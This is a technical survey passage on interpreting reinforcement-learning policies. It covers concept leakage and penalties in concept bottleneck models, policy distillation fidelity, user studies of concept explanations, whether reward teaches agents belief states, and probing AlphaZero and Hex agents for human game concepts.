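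Concept accuracy and answer accuracy don't reveal leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) compares pairs of models that scored similarly on both but leaked different amounts. It measures leaked information about the answer separately from leaked information about other concepts. Leakage between concepts matters when someone corrects a concept. If the "locked" variable also indicates whether the agent has the key, overwriting it changes both facts.

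*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) similarly counts a concept variable as leaking task information if it is more informative about the answer than the true concept is. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* tests for this by training one simple classifier on the predicted concepts and another on the true ones. If the classifier trained on predicted concepts does better, the predictions contain task information that the true concepts don't.

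*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses two further tests. In the first, the researchers give each training image the concept labels of another image and retrain the model. These labels carry no information about the image or the answer, so a model that is still accurate must be getting its information some other way. In the second, they replace all the predicted concepts with their true values. If accuracy falls, the model was relying on something besides the concepts. The paper's model passed both tests, but an earlier design whose output layer uses continuous concept scores leaked heavily.

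The tag game offers a rough version of the second test. In two-against-two simulations, the hard policy won about as often with its own concept values as with corrected ones, so there is no sign that it depended on leaked information. But the algorithm replaced only wrong values, so it may have left a score such as 0.6 in place when the right answer was "yes".

### Penalising the extra information

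*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces leakage to the training objective. The concept loss trains the variable $z_j$ to contain enough information to predict the concept $c_j$, but doesn't penalise any other information in it. $z_j$ could encode the whole image and still have a perfect concept loss.

Their remedy adds a penalty on $I(Z_j; X \mid C_j)$, the information that the variable carries about the input $x$ once the concept's true value is known. To estimate it, they predict the variable from the concept alone and penalise the difference. For a yes-or-no concept, the predicted value $g(c_j)$ is 3 for "yes" and −3 for "no". They also add random noise with a variance of one to the network's output $f_j(x)$. The penalty is then

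$$D_{KL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(f_j(x) - g(c_j)\big)^2$$

At the fork, scores of 0.6 and 0.9 correspond to outputs of 0.41 and 2.20 before the logistic function, with penalties of 3.37 and 0.32. Both penalties reach zero only if the network outputs 3 in each case, which removes the difference between the two scores.

The noise also makes small differences between scores less useful. Scores of 0.98 and 0.99 correspond to outputs only 0.70 apart, so with noise added, the action head could recover the key's position just 64% of the time.

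In principle, the variable can still express how likely the concept is under this penalty, although the noise makes it less precise. If the input only shows that the door is locked with probability $p$, the output with the lowest expected penalty is $3(2p-1)$, which is 0.6 when $p = 0.6$ and 2.4 when $p = 0.9$.

Almudévar and colleagues tested the penalty on five image collections. They left some relevant properties off the concept list and measured the share of uncertainty about those properties that the network's variables removed, beyond what the true concepts revealed. The table shows this leakage and the accuracy of the answers, both in percent, at the strongest penalty setting.

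| Images | Leakage, ordinary network | Leakage, concept bottleneck | Leakage, with penalty | Accuracy, concept bottleneck | Accuracy, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (objects) | 35.0 | 28.1 | 0.0 | 99.9 | 24.9 |
| Shapes3D (objects) | 45.5 | 18.1 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 30.1 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 19.8 | 18.5 | 17.6 | 73.8 | 70.5 |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8 | 3.8 | 2.4 | 77.6 | 73.5 |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 91.1 | 88.7 |

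The most striking result is on MPI3D, where two designs that base their answers on yes-or-no concept values reached only 24.2%, much like the penalised model. The concepts therefore help little with the task. The ordinary bottleneck got most of its 99.9% from information outside them, so they do not explain most of its answers.

On the photographs in CIFAR-10, the penalty removed almost none of the leakage. The researchers acknowledge that complete removal is hard for such varied images. The penalty lowered the concepts' accuracy only slightly, by at most half a percentage point on the three photograph collections.

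Corrections also helped more in models with a weak or moderate penalty than in the other models, especially when some concepts remained uncorrected. In ordinary bottleneck models, correcting several concepts sometimes increased the error. On AwA2, where every model leaked little, the methods performed almost identically.

All of these measurements come from supervised image classification. A policy chooses which states it visits, so a penalty that lowers its reward would also change its training data. The mutual-information penalty of Oguntola and colleagues separates the residual from the beliefs but doesn't limit what a belief variable contains, so it wouldn't solve the problem at the fork.

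### Copying a finished policy

Designers can also leave a good policy as it is and train a second, concept-based policy to imitate it. This is called distillation, and Bekkemoen and Langseth (2025) use it in *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Concept-Based Policy Distillation*. The original policy, or teacher, supplies an action for each state, and the second policy, or student, learns to choose the same action. The SCoBots' trees are trained this way.

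If the student replaces the teacher, its concepts only have to explain its own actions. If the teacher stays in use, the explanation also depends on fidelity, or how closely the student matches the teacher. A simple measure is the share of states in which they choose the same action:

$$F = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d}\big[\mathbf{1}[\pi_{student}(s) = \pi_{teacher}(s)]\big]$$

where $d$ is the distribution of states used for the comparison. If the policies output probabilities, researchers can compare those instead.

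A student policy can earn high reward without high fidelity, meaning consistency with its teacher. *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) criticises earlier methods for raising the student's reward while neglecting fidelity. Its own method includes fidelity in the training signal, and improved both fidelity and performance in the strategy game StarCraft II.

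In the ring of four states from the previous section, for example, moving left from an even state is as good as moving right. A teacher that moves left from the even states and a student that moves right from them earn the same reward but disagree in two of the four states.

The measured agreement between two agents also depends on which states are sampled. After one move, both agents reach an odd state and stay there. If they play for 100 steps from random starting states, they agree on 99.5% of the steps, although they disagree about every move between states.

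Even if the student and teacher always chose the same actions in normal play, they might be using different information. In Pong, a student that uses the ball's position could closely match a teacher that uses the position of the opponent's paddle, because that paddle normally follows the ball. To tell them apart, researchers would have to compare them in a game where the opponent's paddle no longer follows the ball.

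### Do the explanations help people?

Das, Chernova and Kim (2023), in *State2Explanation*, tested whether concept explanations help people play better. Participants played three scored games, watched a well-trained agent play, and then played three more. Depending on their group, they saw no explanation, the agent's next action alone, the estimated values of the possible actions, or an explanation in terms of concepts. One concept explanation was that the agent should play column 4 because it controls the centre and makes three in a row.

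In a Connect 4 study with 75 participants in five groups, people who saw the concept explanations improved significantly more than those in the three other conditions. Explanations generated by the researchers' model worked about as well as ones based on true concept labels.

Lunar Lander, in which players fire engines to land a spacecraft, was harder to explain because each action lasts only a moment and the same concepts keep recurring. In a test with 105 participants in seven groups, ordinary concept explanations brought no significant improvement. People improved significantly more when the researchers both left out concepts that weren't immediately important and combined repeated explanations into one, such as "for the next 4 steps, alternate firing left and right engine to decrease tilt".

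These explanations came from a separate model, not from the agent's own computations. The model matched each state and action to a sentence from a fixed set, and the agent could have chosen the move for another reason. In Connect 4, the model retrieved the wrong explanation 13.9% of the time. The scores came from the reward functions used to train the agents, which gave points for many of the things the explanations mentioned, such as making three in a row. The study is good evidence that concept explanations can teach a game, but it didn't test whether people understood the agent or could predict what it would do.

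A newer study connects the explanation more closely to the policy. Ji, Li and colleagues, in *Learning to Explain* (2025), divide each game frame into small patches and train the policy to link the important ones to named concepts, such as "dinosaur". A separate network, trained on frames that people had annotated, supplies the correct links during training. The policy then computes its action from a weighted sum with one term per concept:

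$$\Pr(i \mid x) = \mathrm{softmax}_i\Big(\sum_c \beta_c\, \gamma_c(x)\Big)$$

Here $\gamma_c(x)$ is the average weight of concept $c$ in frame $x$, and $\beta_c$ contains that concept's fixed contribution to each action $i$. The policy scored higher than ordinary PPO in five of six Atari games and about the same in Pong. In the user study, participants preferred its explanations to those of several earlier methods, and its explanations matched human judgement better.

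The equation shows exactly how the weights determine the action. But the weights are continuous numbers, so they could leak information as the score at the fork did. Training the explanations to resemble human annotations also makes them look right to people, but it doesn't show that the policy uses "dinosaur" as a person would.

### When a concept value counts as a reason

Suppose the corridor agent moves left and its concept layer has the value "locked". If the agent moves left because of the lock, changing only that value to "unlocked" should make it move right. Researchers have to test this in the state where they want to explain the action, because once the agent has the key, "locked" can still be correct but no longer explains the agent's move.

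The variable also has to represent what its name suggests. If the layer's score for "locked" is already correct, replacing it with the true value shouldn't change the action. For an uncertain belief, researchers can check whether the door is locked as often as the belief implies, and whether situations with the same beliefs lead to the same action. If the policy has a residual, they also need to rule out a second copy of the concept in it.

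As with the red doors, a variable can pass all these checks by tracking something that coincides with the concept, so the checks have to include cases where the two differ. To find such cases, someone must first suspect the shortcut, and in Pong the researchers suspected it only after reading the tree.

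## Does reward alone teach an agent the hidden state?

Most of the policies in the previous sections were given named concepts to learn. Ordinary recurrent agents learn only from reward, so anything their memory vectors contain about the environment is a by-product. Researchers often assume this by-product is a belief state. For example, *Dynamics-Aligned Representation Learning under Induced Partial Observability* (2026) describes recurrent networks as implicit estimators of the belief state.

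### Why a good agent might learn a belief

Suppose an agent adopts a plan, meaning a rule for choosing all its later actions from its later observations. Given the current state, the past has no further influence on what happens. The plan's expected return is therefore an average over the possible current states, weighted by the belief:

$$V_{plan}(b) = \sum_s b(s)\, V_{plan}(s)$$

Two histories that lead to the same belief give every plan the same value, so they have the same best plan. In the corridor, the value of trying the door depends on how likely it is to be locked, whatever sequence of flashes led to that belief. An agent that computes the belief can therefore discard its history without losing any reward.

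This argument shows that the belief is enough, but an agent may need less. Once the flashes have ended, the corridor agent needs only one bit recording whether its belief is above 0.70. Its memory could also hold more than the belief, such as every flash in order. The argument doesn't show whether training on reward will find any of these solutions.

### Mazes and mountains

Lambrechts and colleagues tested the idea by training recurrent networks to predict Q-values and comparing their memory vectors with the correct beliefs.

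One of their tasks, the T-Maze, is a corridor 50 or 100 cells long with a junction at the far end. The agent's first observation shows whether the treasure lies up or down from the junction. After that, it observes only "corridor" until it reaches the junction. The agent gets a reward of 4 for reaching the treasure and −0.1 for a wrong turn or a bump into a wall. In a stochastic version, 30% of moves go in a random direction, so the agent can lose track of its position.

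In the other task, Mountain Hike, the agent crosses a map towards a summit and observes only a noisy measure of its altitude. Its reward at each step is its altitude relative to the summit. A harder version also hides which way the agent is facing.

The researchers compared five kinds of recurrent cell, the component that updates the memory. Two were the widely used LSTM and GRU, and a third was the MGU, a simplified relative. The other two, BRC and nBRC, were designed to hold information for a long time. The researchers trained each kind four times per task.

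To measure how much a memory vector $h$ reveals about the belief $b$, they estimated the mutual information between them. A separate network $T$ learned to give high scores to real pairs of $h$ and $b$ and low scores to shuffled pairs. Its scores give a lower bound:

$$I(h;b) \ge \mathbb{E}_{real}\big[T(h,b)\big] - \log \mathbb{E}_{shuffled}\big[e^{T(h,b)}\big]$$

Mutual information generally rose during training, and networks with higher mutual information tended to earn higher returns. The table gives the correlations between mutual information and return across all cells and stages of training.

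| Task | Linear correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| T-Maze, 50 cells | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| T-Maze, 100 cells | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Stochastic T-Maze, 50 cells | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Mountain Hike | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Mountain Hike, unknown direction | 0.60 | 0.62 |

The recurrent cells that earned lower returns also had less information about the belief. The LSTM did poorly in the mazes, and so did the GRU when the corridor was 100 cells long. In both deterministic mazes, every network that reached the maximum return had at least about 5 bits of mutual information. The best networks in the shorter maze reached about 6.5 bits, close to the limit of $\log_2 102 = 6.67$ bits for its 102 non-terminal states.

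An agent can play perfectly with far less than 5 bits by remembering one bit, up or down, and moving right until it sees the junction. If it visits all 102 states equally often, that bit and its current observation give only about 1.3 bits of information about the state. Most of the measured information must therefore be about the agent's position in the corridor. The networks need the position to predict Q-values, which rise by about 2% with every step towards the treasure. As Lambrechts and colleagues note, predicting Q-values generally takes more information than choosing the best action.

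The total also can't show whether a network has learned the bit that matters, which is the direction to turn. Position alone accounts for up to 5.67 bits, so a network could exceed 5 bits without encoding that direction.

The correlations between return and mutual information could also arise because some agents stay near the start of the corridor. These agents get a low return, and they visit few states, so there is less for their memory to be informative about. Lambrechts and colleagues checked this for the GRU by also measuring mutual information on histories from noisier policies, including a completely random one. It still rose during training, although it was lower when the actions were noisier.

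### What the memory drops and what it keeps

If reward shapes the memory, the agent should lose information that doesn't affect reward. To test this, Lambrechts and colleagues added one or four variables that drifted at random and that the agent observed only through noise. In the 50-cell maze, the GRU's information about the original variables rose during training while its information about the extra ones fell. Both kept changing long after the agent was playing optimally.

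Some irrelevant information remained. With four extra variables, the GRU still had more bits about them than about the maze, because there was much more to know about them. The BRC was an exception in the maze, where its information about the extra variables didn't fall. With four of them, it also didn't learn more about the relevant variables or earn a high return.

An untrained recurrent network already holds a good deal of information about past inputs, because even random weights mix them into its memory. Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, measured how much training adds. They trained 50-unit networks only to predict future reward in a simulated mouse experiment. A drink usually came a second or two after an odour, but in one version no drink came on 10% of trials. A linear readout of the trained networks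 explained 61% to 67% of the variance in the correct beliefs, compared with 38% to 41% for untrained networks.

Training on a single number, the expected reward, made the memory more informative about a belief over 25 states. But the effect depended on the network's size. Smaller networks could predict reward just as well with memories that resembled beliefs less.

### Agents that have to work out which task they face

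Meta-reinforcement learning trains an agent on many related tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. In the recurrent version, the agent's memory carries over from one episode to the next while the network's weights stay fixed. The hidden state then includes which task the agent is facing, which it must infer from experience to perform well.

*What Is Going On Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* (Alver and Precup, 2021) proposed that the memory of such an agent acts as a belief about the task. In one test, the agent had ten pulls on two levers, only one of which gave a reward. Alver and Precup compared an ordinary agent with a second agent whose memory they erased after every pull. They told the second agent the correct lever after its first pull. Both agents averaged 9.5 rewards, the best possible average when the first pull is a guess. Knowing the correct lever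 is therefore enough to explain the ordinary agent's performance, but the comparison doesn't show how its memory stores that knowledge. The test also never required the agent to represent partial confidence, such as an 80% chance that a given lever was correct, because one pull removed all uncertainty.

Their account predicts that an agent will fail when rewards are rare and are its only evidence about which task it faces, because it can't update its belief. Alver and Precup had found earlier that these agents perform poorly with sparse rewards.

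*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) examined the memory of trained agents and reported that these agents and ideal Bayesian agents could approximately simulate each other. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) extended this kind of comparison to a wider range of tasks and found an important difference between simulating the Bayesian agent with the trained one and doing the reverse.

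Researchers trained one network to convert an agent's memory vectors into beliefs and another to convert beliefs into memory vectors. If the memory is equivalent to the belief, both conversions should work. For agents trained only on reward, converting beliefs into memory vectors produced large errors, even in tasks where the agents earned nearly the best possible return. Their memory vectors differed between histories that lead to the same belief.

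In the corridor, a single "locked" flash gives a belief of 0.80, and so does the sequence "locked, unlocked, locked". A memory that stores the whole sequence holds a different vector in each case. A probe could recover 0.80 from either vector, but nobody could reconstruct the memory from 0.80 alone. Kuo and colleagues also recovered beliefs from the recurrent layer of an untrained network when the conversion network was powerful enough. Successful decoding therefore doesn't show that the agent has learned to compute a belief.

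*Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) raises the question of where an ordinary memory vector represents uncertainty. It proposes giving the agent separate summaries of its state estimate and its uncertainty.

### A hidden machine that the agent partly controls

In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) studied tasks in which agents often failed to learn the state at all. Each task is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states and a rule for how each input symbol changes the state. At every step, the agent chooses the symbol with probability 0.5, and otherwise the environment picks one at random. The agent receives a reward of 1 if the machine ends in an accepting state and 0 otherwise.

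The agent sees every symbol but never the state. Because the starting state and the rule are fixed, the symbols determine the state exactly. A correct belief would always give one state a probability of 1, so the agent has no uncertainty to track. It only has to learn to compute the state from the symbols it has seen and update it as new ones arrive.

In the parity task, the symbols are 0 and 1, and the agent succeeds if the total number of 1s is even. Let $V(q,r)$ be the chance of success under best play from state $q$ with $r$ steps left, and let $\delta(q,a)$ be the state that follows $q$ after symbol $a$. With $c$ for the probability that the agent controls a step,

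$$V(q,r) = c\,\max_a V\big(\delta(q,a),\,r-1\big) + (1-c)\,\operatorname{mean}_a V\big(\delta(q,a),\,r-1\big)$$

With one step left, an agent that controls the step can always make the total even if it knows whether the total so far is even or odd. If the environment controls the step, the chance of an even total is one half. The best possible success rate is therefore $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$ from either state, and it stays at 0.75 however many steps are left. Random play succeeds half the time. Allchin divides each agent's success rate by the best possible rate, so random play scores $0.5/0.75 = 0.67$ and perfect play scores 1.

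Two further measurements help to explain a low score. The probe gap is the accuracy of a linear probe for the machine's state minus the accuracy of always guessing the most common state. The supervised capacity test trains the same kind of network directly on the true states. The GRU reached 100% accuracy on this test, even on sequences four times as long as those in training. So when a GRU trained on reward doesn't encode the state, it had the capacity to do so but didn't learn to.

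Allchin calls this failure a perception gap. In a planning gap, the probe finds the state but the agent still plays poorly. When the target was a sequence ending in 1000, for example, the probe beat the baseline by 0.62 but the agent scored only 0.41. Two agents with similar rewards can have opposite problems, so reward alone isn't enough to identify which problem an agent has.

### Weak training, stronger training and parity

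Allchin compared two policy-gradient methods, the simpler A2C and the stronger PPO, which many of the earlier experiments used. Each ran in two versions, one giving every action full credit for the final reward and one giving earlier actions less. The second task in the table treats the symbols as a binary number that has to be divisible by three.

| Training | Parity: score | Parity: probe gap | Divisible by three: score | Divisible by three: probe gap |
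|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 0.67 | – | 0.48 | – |
| A2C, full credit | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| A2C, discounted credit | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| PPO, full credit | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| PPO, discounted credit | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.21 |

On parity, A2C did no better than random play, and the probe found almost no trace of the hidden state. PPO learned part of the state, although its results varied widely across five runs. PPO scored 0.80, which corresponds to a 60% success rate, compared with 50% for random play and 75% for perfect play. Its probe gap was far below the supervised network's gap of about 0.46.

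Five times as much training raised A2C's score on divisibility by three from 0.51 to 0.95 and its probe gap from 0.02 to 0.34. The extra training did not change its results on parity.

### Machines that never forget

Allchin found that whether the automaton is a *permutation automaton* predicts many of these failures before training. In a permutation automaton, no symbol takes two different states to the same next state. Parity is an example, because a 1 swaps even and odd and a 0 leaves both unchanged. Every earlier symbol still matters, so the agent has to keep a running count.

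A machine that accepts binary numbers divisible by two also has two states, but it isn't a permutation automaton. A 0 always leads to the accepting state and a 1 to the other, so only the last symbol matters. PPO scored 0.97 on this task.

To test the prediction, Allchin generated 153 new automata with three to seven states and trained five PPO agents on each. Probe *recovery* is the fraction of the possible improvement over the baseline that the probe achieves, so a probe with 75% accuracy has a recovery of 0.5 if the baseline is 50%. Allchin classified an automaton as having a perception gap if average recovery was below 0.5, and as solved if the probe passed and the score was at least 0.85.

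| Automata | Number | Perception gap | Planning gap | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 103 | 86 | 8 | 9 |
| Other | 50 | 20 | 13 | 17 |

The 86 failures don't depend much on the details of the probe. A nonlinear probe gave nearly the same classification. So did grouping together states that have the same value and call for the same actions, which checks whether the agents were merely ignoring distinctions they didn't need. Agents that failed may still have learned something about the hidden state, since a recovery of 0.4 counts as a failure.

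The sample deliberately contains many permutation automata, so the overall failure rate is weak evidence about ordinary tasks. Allchin also extracted automata from real systems. The checksum in product barcodes gave a permutation automaton, and the probe stayed at chance. Seven records of business and hospital processes gave non-permutation automata, and agents could learn all of them.

Most of the automata with perception gaps also played badly. Their median score was 0.48, and only two of the 106 scored 0.85 or more. This makes the results much easier to reconcile with those of Lambrechts and colleagues, since agents that earned high rewards usually encoded the state in both sets of experiments. The automata show that training on reward can often fail to produce such an agent, even when the network is capable of the task.

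### Why parity is harder than a maze

The deterministic T-Maze also has no uncertainty after the first observation, so uncertainty can't explain the difference. A better explanation is how long the hidden fact affects the reward.

In the T-Maze, the treasure never moves. An agent that reaches the junction earns 4 for the correct turn and loses 0.1 for the wrong one, and it has to remember a single observation to know which turn is correct. Lambrechts and colleagues also made the reward easier to find by biasing the agent's exploratory moves to the right.

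In parity, a single random symbol makes an even and an odd total equally likely, which erases the effect of every earlier action on the reward. Suppose the agent hasn't yet learned to react to the symbols it sees. An action with ten steps still to come can then affect the result only if the agent controls all ten, which has a probability of $0.5^{10}$, or about 1 in 1,000. For permutation automata in general, Allchin proves that the learning signal for an action with $s$ steps still to come is at most proportional to

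$$\big(c + (1-c)\,\sigma\big)^s$$

where $\sigma$, assumed to be less than 1, measures how much of the difference between states survives one random symbol. For parity, $\sigma = 0$.

The last action has no later steps to dilute its effect. But the right choice depends on whether the total is even or odd, so each symbol is right half the time for a network that doesn't yet track the total. Such a network gains nothing from its last action, and reward does little to teach it to track the total until it can use the total to choose that action.

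The proof doesn't show that learning is impossible. An agent that learns to cancel each random 1 with a 1 of its own avoids the dilution, and PPO made some progress on parity. The proof also can't explain most of the 20 failures among the other automata, where the state usually affected the reward for longer.

Mountain Hike is easier in a different way, because the reward at every step equals the agent's altitude, which the agent also observes with noise. Learning to predict future reward is therefore close to learning to predict future observations.

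### What prediction adds

Researchers can add a prediction task to training so that the memory doesn't depend on reward alone. Allchin tested this with a harder counter, in which the binary number has to be divisible by five. At each step the agent saw one extra symbol, which identified the machine's state with probability $\beta$ and was random otherwise. The network also had to predict this symbol before seeing it.

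| Extra symbol | Prediction task | Score | Probe gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| always random ($\beta = 0$) | yes | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| informative 10% of the time ($\beta = 0.1$) | no | 0.90 | 0.38 |
| informative 10% of the time ($\beta = 0.1$) | yes | 0.93 | 0.47 |

The network learned nothing about the state from predicting random symbols. Making the observations informative produced most of the improvement, even without a prediction task. Adding the task raised the probe gap to 0.47, about the same as the gap from training the network on the true states. The task helped most on sequences longer than any in training, where the score rose from 0.61 to 0.80.

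Kuo and colleagues found that prediction helped more in tasks where the agent has to seek information. In one task, ten levers pay 1 or 5, and an eleventh pays little but its payout reveals which lever pays 5. Agents trained only on reward learned to pull the eleventh lever first but didn't consistently use what it revealed. Agents whose memory learned to predict the next observation and reward found the best policy. They also had a layer that closely matched the correct belief, in both directions of the conversion test. The match didn't improve further when the policy's learning signal also trained the memory, so the prediction task accounted for most of it.

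*Learning Belief Representations for Partially Observable Deep RL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) used a stronger training signal, the true state. Unlike the semantic beliefs described earlier, its beliefs are about learned features. One network learns a compact code for whatever affects future rewards and isn't already visible to the agent. A recurrent network then learns to predict a distribution over that code from the agent's history, and the policy acts on the prediction.

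In the Sphinx task, one of three boxes contains a reward of 1. The agent can give up 0.2 of reward to have a sphinx briefly reveal the right box. Asking and then opening that box earns 0.8, while guessing without asking earns 0.33 on average. But an agent that asks before it has learned to use the answer earns only 0.13 on average, so it initially learns from reward to stop asking. Learning to predict the hidden state avoids this problem, because the sphinx's answer improves the prediction immediately.

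Every method Wang and colleagues tested learned to ask when asking carried no penalty. With a penalty of 0.2, their own method was close to optimal, while recurrent PPO did no better than opening a box at random. With a penalty of 0.3, only their method succeeded.

Guo, Azar and colleagues (2018) had already shown in *Neural Predictive Belief Representations* that learning by prediction also misses some information. They trained recurrent networks without reward, on the observations of agents moving at random. The most successful networks learned to tell the real observation up to 30 steps ahead from one picked at random. Their memories encoded the agent's position and the uncertainty about it. In a simple grid world, the position estimate decoded from memory spread over many cells until the agent saw a wall, then narrowed to three.

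However, the memories held little about objects placed at random. Guo and colleagues suspected that these objects had too little effect on what the agent saw later, so they built two versions of a room. In one, touching an object did nothing, and the network lost track of an object as soon as the agent turned away. In the other, touching an object sent the agent back to the start, and the network remembered where the objects were. When it had seen only one of them, it narrowed down where the other could be.

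## Which human concepts can be read from a policy that was never taught them?

Chess players can see the whole board, but they still have to judge what the arrangement of pieces means. People have named many features that help with this, such as a safe king or an advantage in pieces. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, learned chess by playing against itself, without using human games, so any human chess concepts in its network were not copied from people.

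McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, including former world chess champion Vladimir Kramnik, searched the network for these concepts in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022).

### Probing every block and checkpoint

AlphaZero's network takes a chess position and outputs a probability for each move and a value $v$ between −1 and 1, which predicts the result. During a game, a search procedure uses the network to evaluate many possible continuations before picking a move. The network is then trained to predict the search's choices and the results of the games. McGrath and colleagues studied only the network, and the move it rates most probable isn't always the one AlphaZero would play after searching.

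The network has 20 blocks, each of which adds something to the activations it receives:

$$z_{d+1} = z_d + f_d(z_d)$$

where $z_0$ encodes the board. The researchers saved copies of the network, called checkpoints, throughout a million training steps.

McGrath and colleagues took many of their concepts from Stockfish 8, the program that AlphaZero played in its evaluation matches. Until 2020, Stockfish judged positions mainly with a formula its programmers wrote by hand, as *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) explains. The formula scores material (the value of each side's pieces), king safety, mobility (how freely the pieces can move), threats and other features, and combines these scores into a total. McGrath and colleagues also programmed 116 concepts of their own.

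They computed the concepts for every position in 100,000 human games. For each concept, block and checkpoint, they then trained a separate linear probe $g_w$ on up to 100,000 of those positions:

$$w^* = \arg\min_w\ L\big(g_w(z_d),\, c(z_0)\big) + \lambda |w|$$

$L$ is the prediction error, and the penalty $\lambda|w|$ favours probes that use few activations. The researchers tested each probe on 30,000 other positions. For numerical concepts, they report $r^2$, the share of the concept's variance that the probe predicts. For yes-or-no concepts, they rescale accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect probe scores 1. An accuracy of 90%, for example, becomes 0.8.

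A "what–when–where" plot shows these scores for one concept at every block and checkpoint. It includes two baselines, the raw board (block 0) and the untrained network (step 0). If a probe does better than both, training has made the concept easier to read.

A concept can become easier to read from a network's activations without the network adding information. For example, the board already determines whether a king is in check. But a rook gives check only if the squares between it and the king are empty, and a weighted sum of individual squares can't express that condition in general. The network can combine the squares over several blocks until a weighted sum of its activations can express it.

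### What the probes found

For many concepts, probes on the activations clearly beat probes on the raw board, but only after about 32,000 training steps. After that point in training, scores rose steeply over roughly the first ten blocks of the network and then levelled off. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the later blocks are used to choose moves or to compute features that weren't on their list of concepts. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* later looked for concepts that people lack and taught some to grandmasters.

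McGrath and colleagues plot the accuracies and describe many concepts as predictable with high but not perfect accuracy. The most complex concept, Stockfish's total score, was easiest to read at block 10 after a million training steps. For a concept of middling difficulty, whether the opponent could checkmate on the next move, the prediction score kept rising through the network. This concept requires looking one move ahead. According to a summary in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026), a simple concept, whether a player still has both bishops, was clearest late in training and in the middle to late layers.

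Some concepts became harder to read later in training. The score for Stockfish's "threats" concept rose and then fell as AlphaZero improved. Material also became less predictable from the later blocks after 100,000 training steps.

A probe's errors can also be informative. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where the probe for Stockfish's total score was furthest off. In all 12 where the probe was too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen as part of an exchange. Stockfish's formula can ignore this because Stockfish keeps searching until the exchange is over. AlphaZero's search can stop partway through an exchange, so its network probably has to anticipate the capture. These errors may therefore reflect something the network computes and the formula leaves out.

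### Which concepts predict AlphaZero's evaluation

McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict the network's value output from the concepts alone:

$$\hat v = \tanh(w \cdot c + b)$$

When $c$ contained only the differences in the number of each piece, the weights after about 128,000 training steps were close to the values that beginners learn, which are three pawns for a knight or bishop, five for a rook and nine for a queen.

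The researchers then used six parts of Stockfish's formula instead. Material and space (control of territory) had detectable weights after 2,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility had them only after 8,000, and those weights stayed small until about 32,000. Imbalance, which gives bonuses for certain combinations of pieces, briefly had a small weight that then fell back to almost zero. Probes could read imbalance from the early blocks but not from the last one, so the network probably doesn't use it directly to evaluate positions.

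Kramnik's assessment fits this order. Before seeing the other results, he studied games between checkpoints. He thought the version from step 16,000 evaluated material only crudely, and it lost all 100 games to the version from step 32,000. He thought the version from step 64,000 evaluated king safety better than the step 32,000 version, which lost 79 games to it and drew 20.

These weights describe the network's output, not how the network computes it. Extra material helps win games, so any program that predicts results well will tend to give higher scores to positions with more material. The piece values would look much the same whether or not the network adds up pieces.

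A concept can also match a network poorly because the formula defines it badly, even if the network takes the concept into account. *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* (Pálsson and Björnsson, 2023) compared Stockfish's handwritten formula with the neural network that newer versions use to evaluate positions. A linear combination of the formula's concepts explained less than half of the variation in the network's evaluations. King safety, as the formula defines it, matched the network poorly. Yet the network evaluated attacks on the king more realistically than the formula, which often overestimated the danger from a single rook or queen.

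### Different runs and different openings

McGrath and colleagues repeated the probing on a second training run of AlphaZero and published the plots, but they don't quantify how closely the two runs agree. Different training runs did learn different openings. In the Ruy Lopez, a chess opening, Black has two main replies on the third move, which many experts consider equally good. Two of four training runs gave the Berlin defence, a knight move, probabilities of 93% and 89%, while the other two gave the alternative, a pawn move, 89% and 86%.

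AlphaZero's openings also developed differently from people's. The researchers measured the variety of first moves in bits of entropy. White has 20 legal first moves, so choosing among them at random gives $\log_2 20 = 4.32$ bits, which was the untrained network's entropy.

| | Entropy of the first move | Equivalent number of equally likely moves |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, untrained | 4.32 bits | 20 |
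| AlphaZero, after a million steps | 2.86 bits | 7.3 |
| People, 1400–1800 | 0.33 bits | 1.3 |
| People, end of the 20th century | 1.87 bits | 3.7 |

AlphaZero started by trying every opening move and then narrowed its choices, while people at first overwhelmingly preferred to move the king's pawn and later varied their openings more. McGrath and colleagues point out that the comparison isn't quite fair, because the human records come from relatively expert players and AlphaZero's include its time as a beginner.

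Much of the change in AlphaZero's openings happened between training steps 25,000 and 60,000. After White moves the king's pawn two squares, the network's combined probability for four common replies rose from 20%, their share of the 20 legal moves, to 80%. Many concepts became readable around the same time. The timing suggests a connection, but both changes could also result from the network getting better at chess.

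### Testing play as well as activations in Hex

In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) asked similar questions about Hex, a game where each player tries to build an unbroken chain between two opposite sides of a board. They studied an agent that another researcher had trained with AlphaZero's method on a nine-by-nine board.

The nine concepts are patterns that people teach to new players. In a bridge, for example, two pieces of the same colour share two empty neighbouring cells. If the opponent fills one, the player fills the other to connect the pieces. A dead cell is an empty cell that can't affect the result, whichever player fills it.

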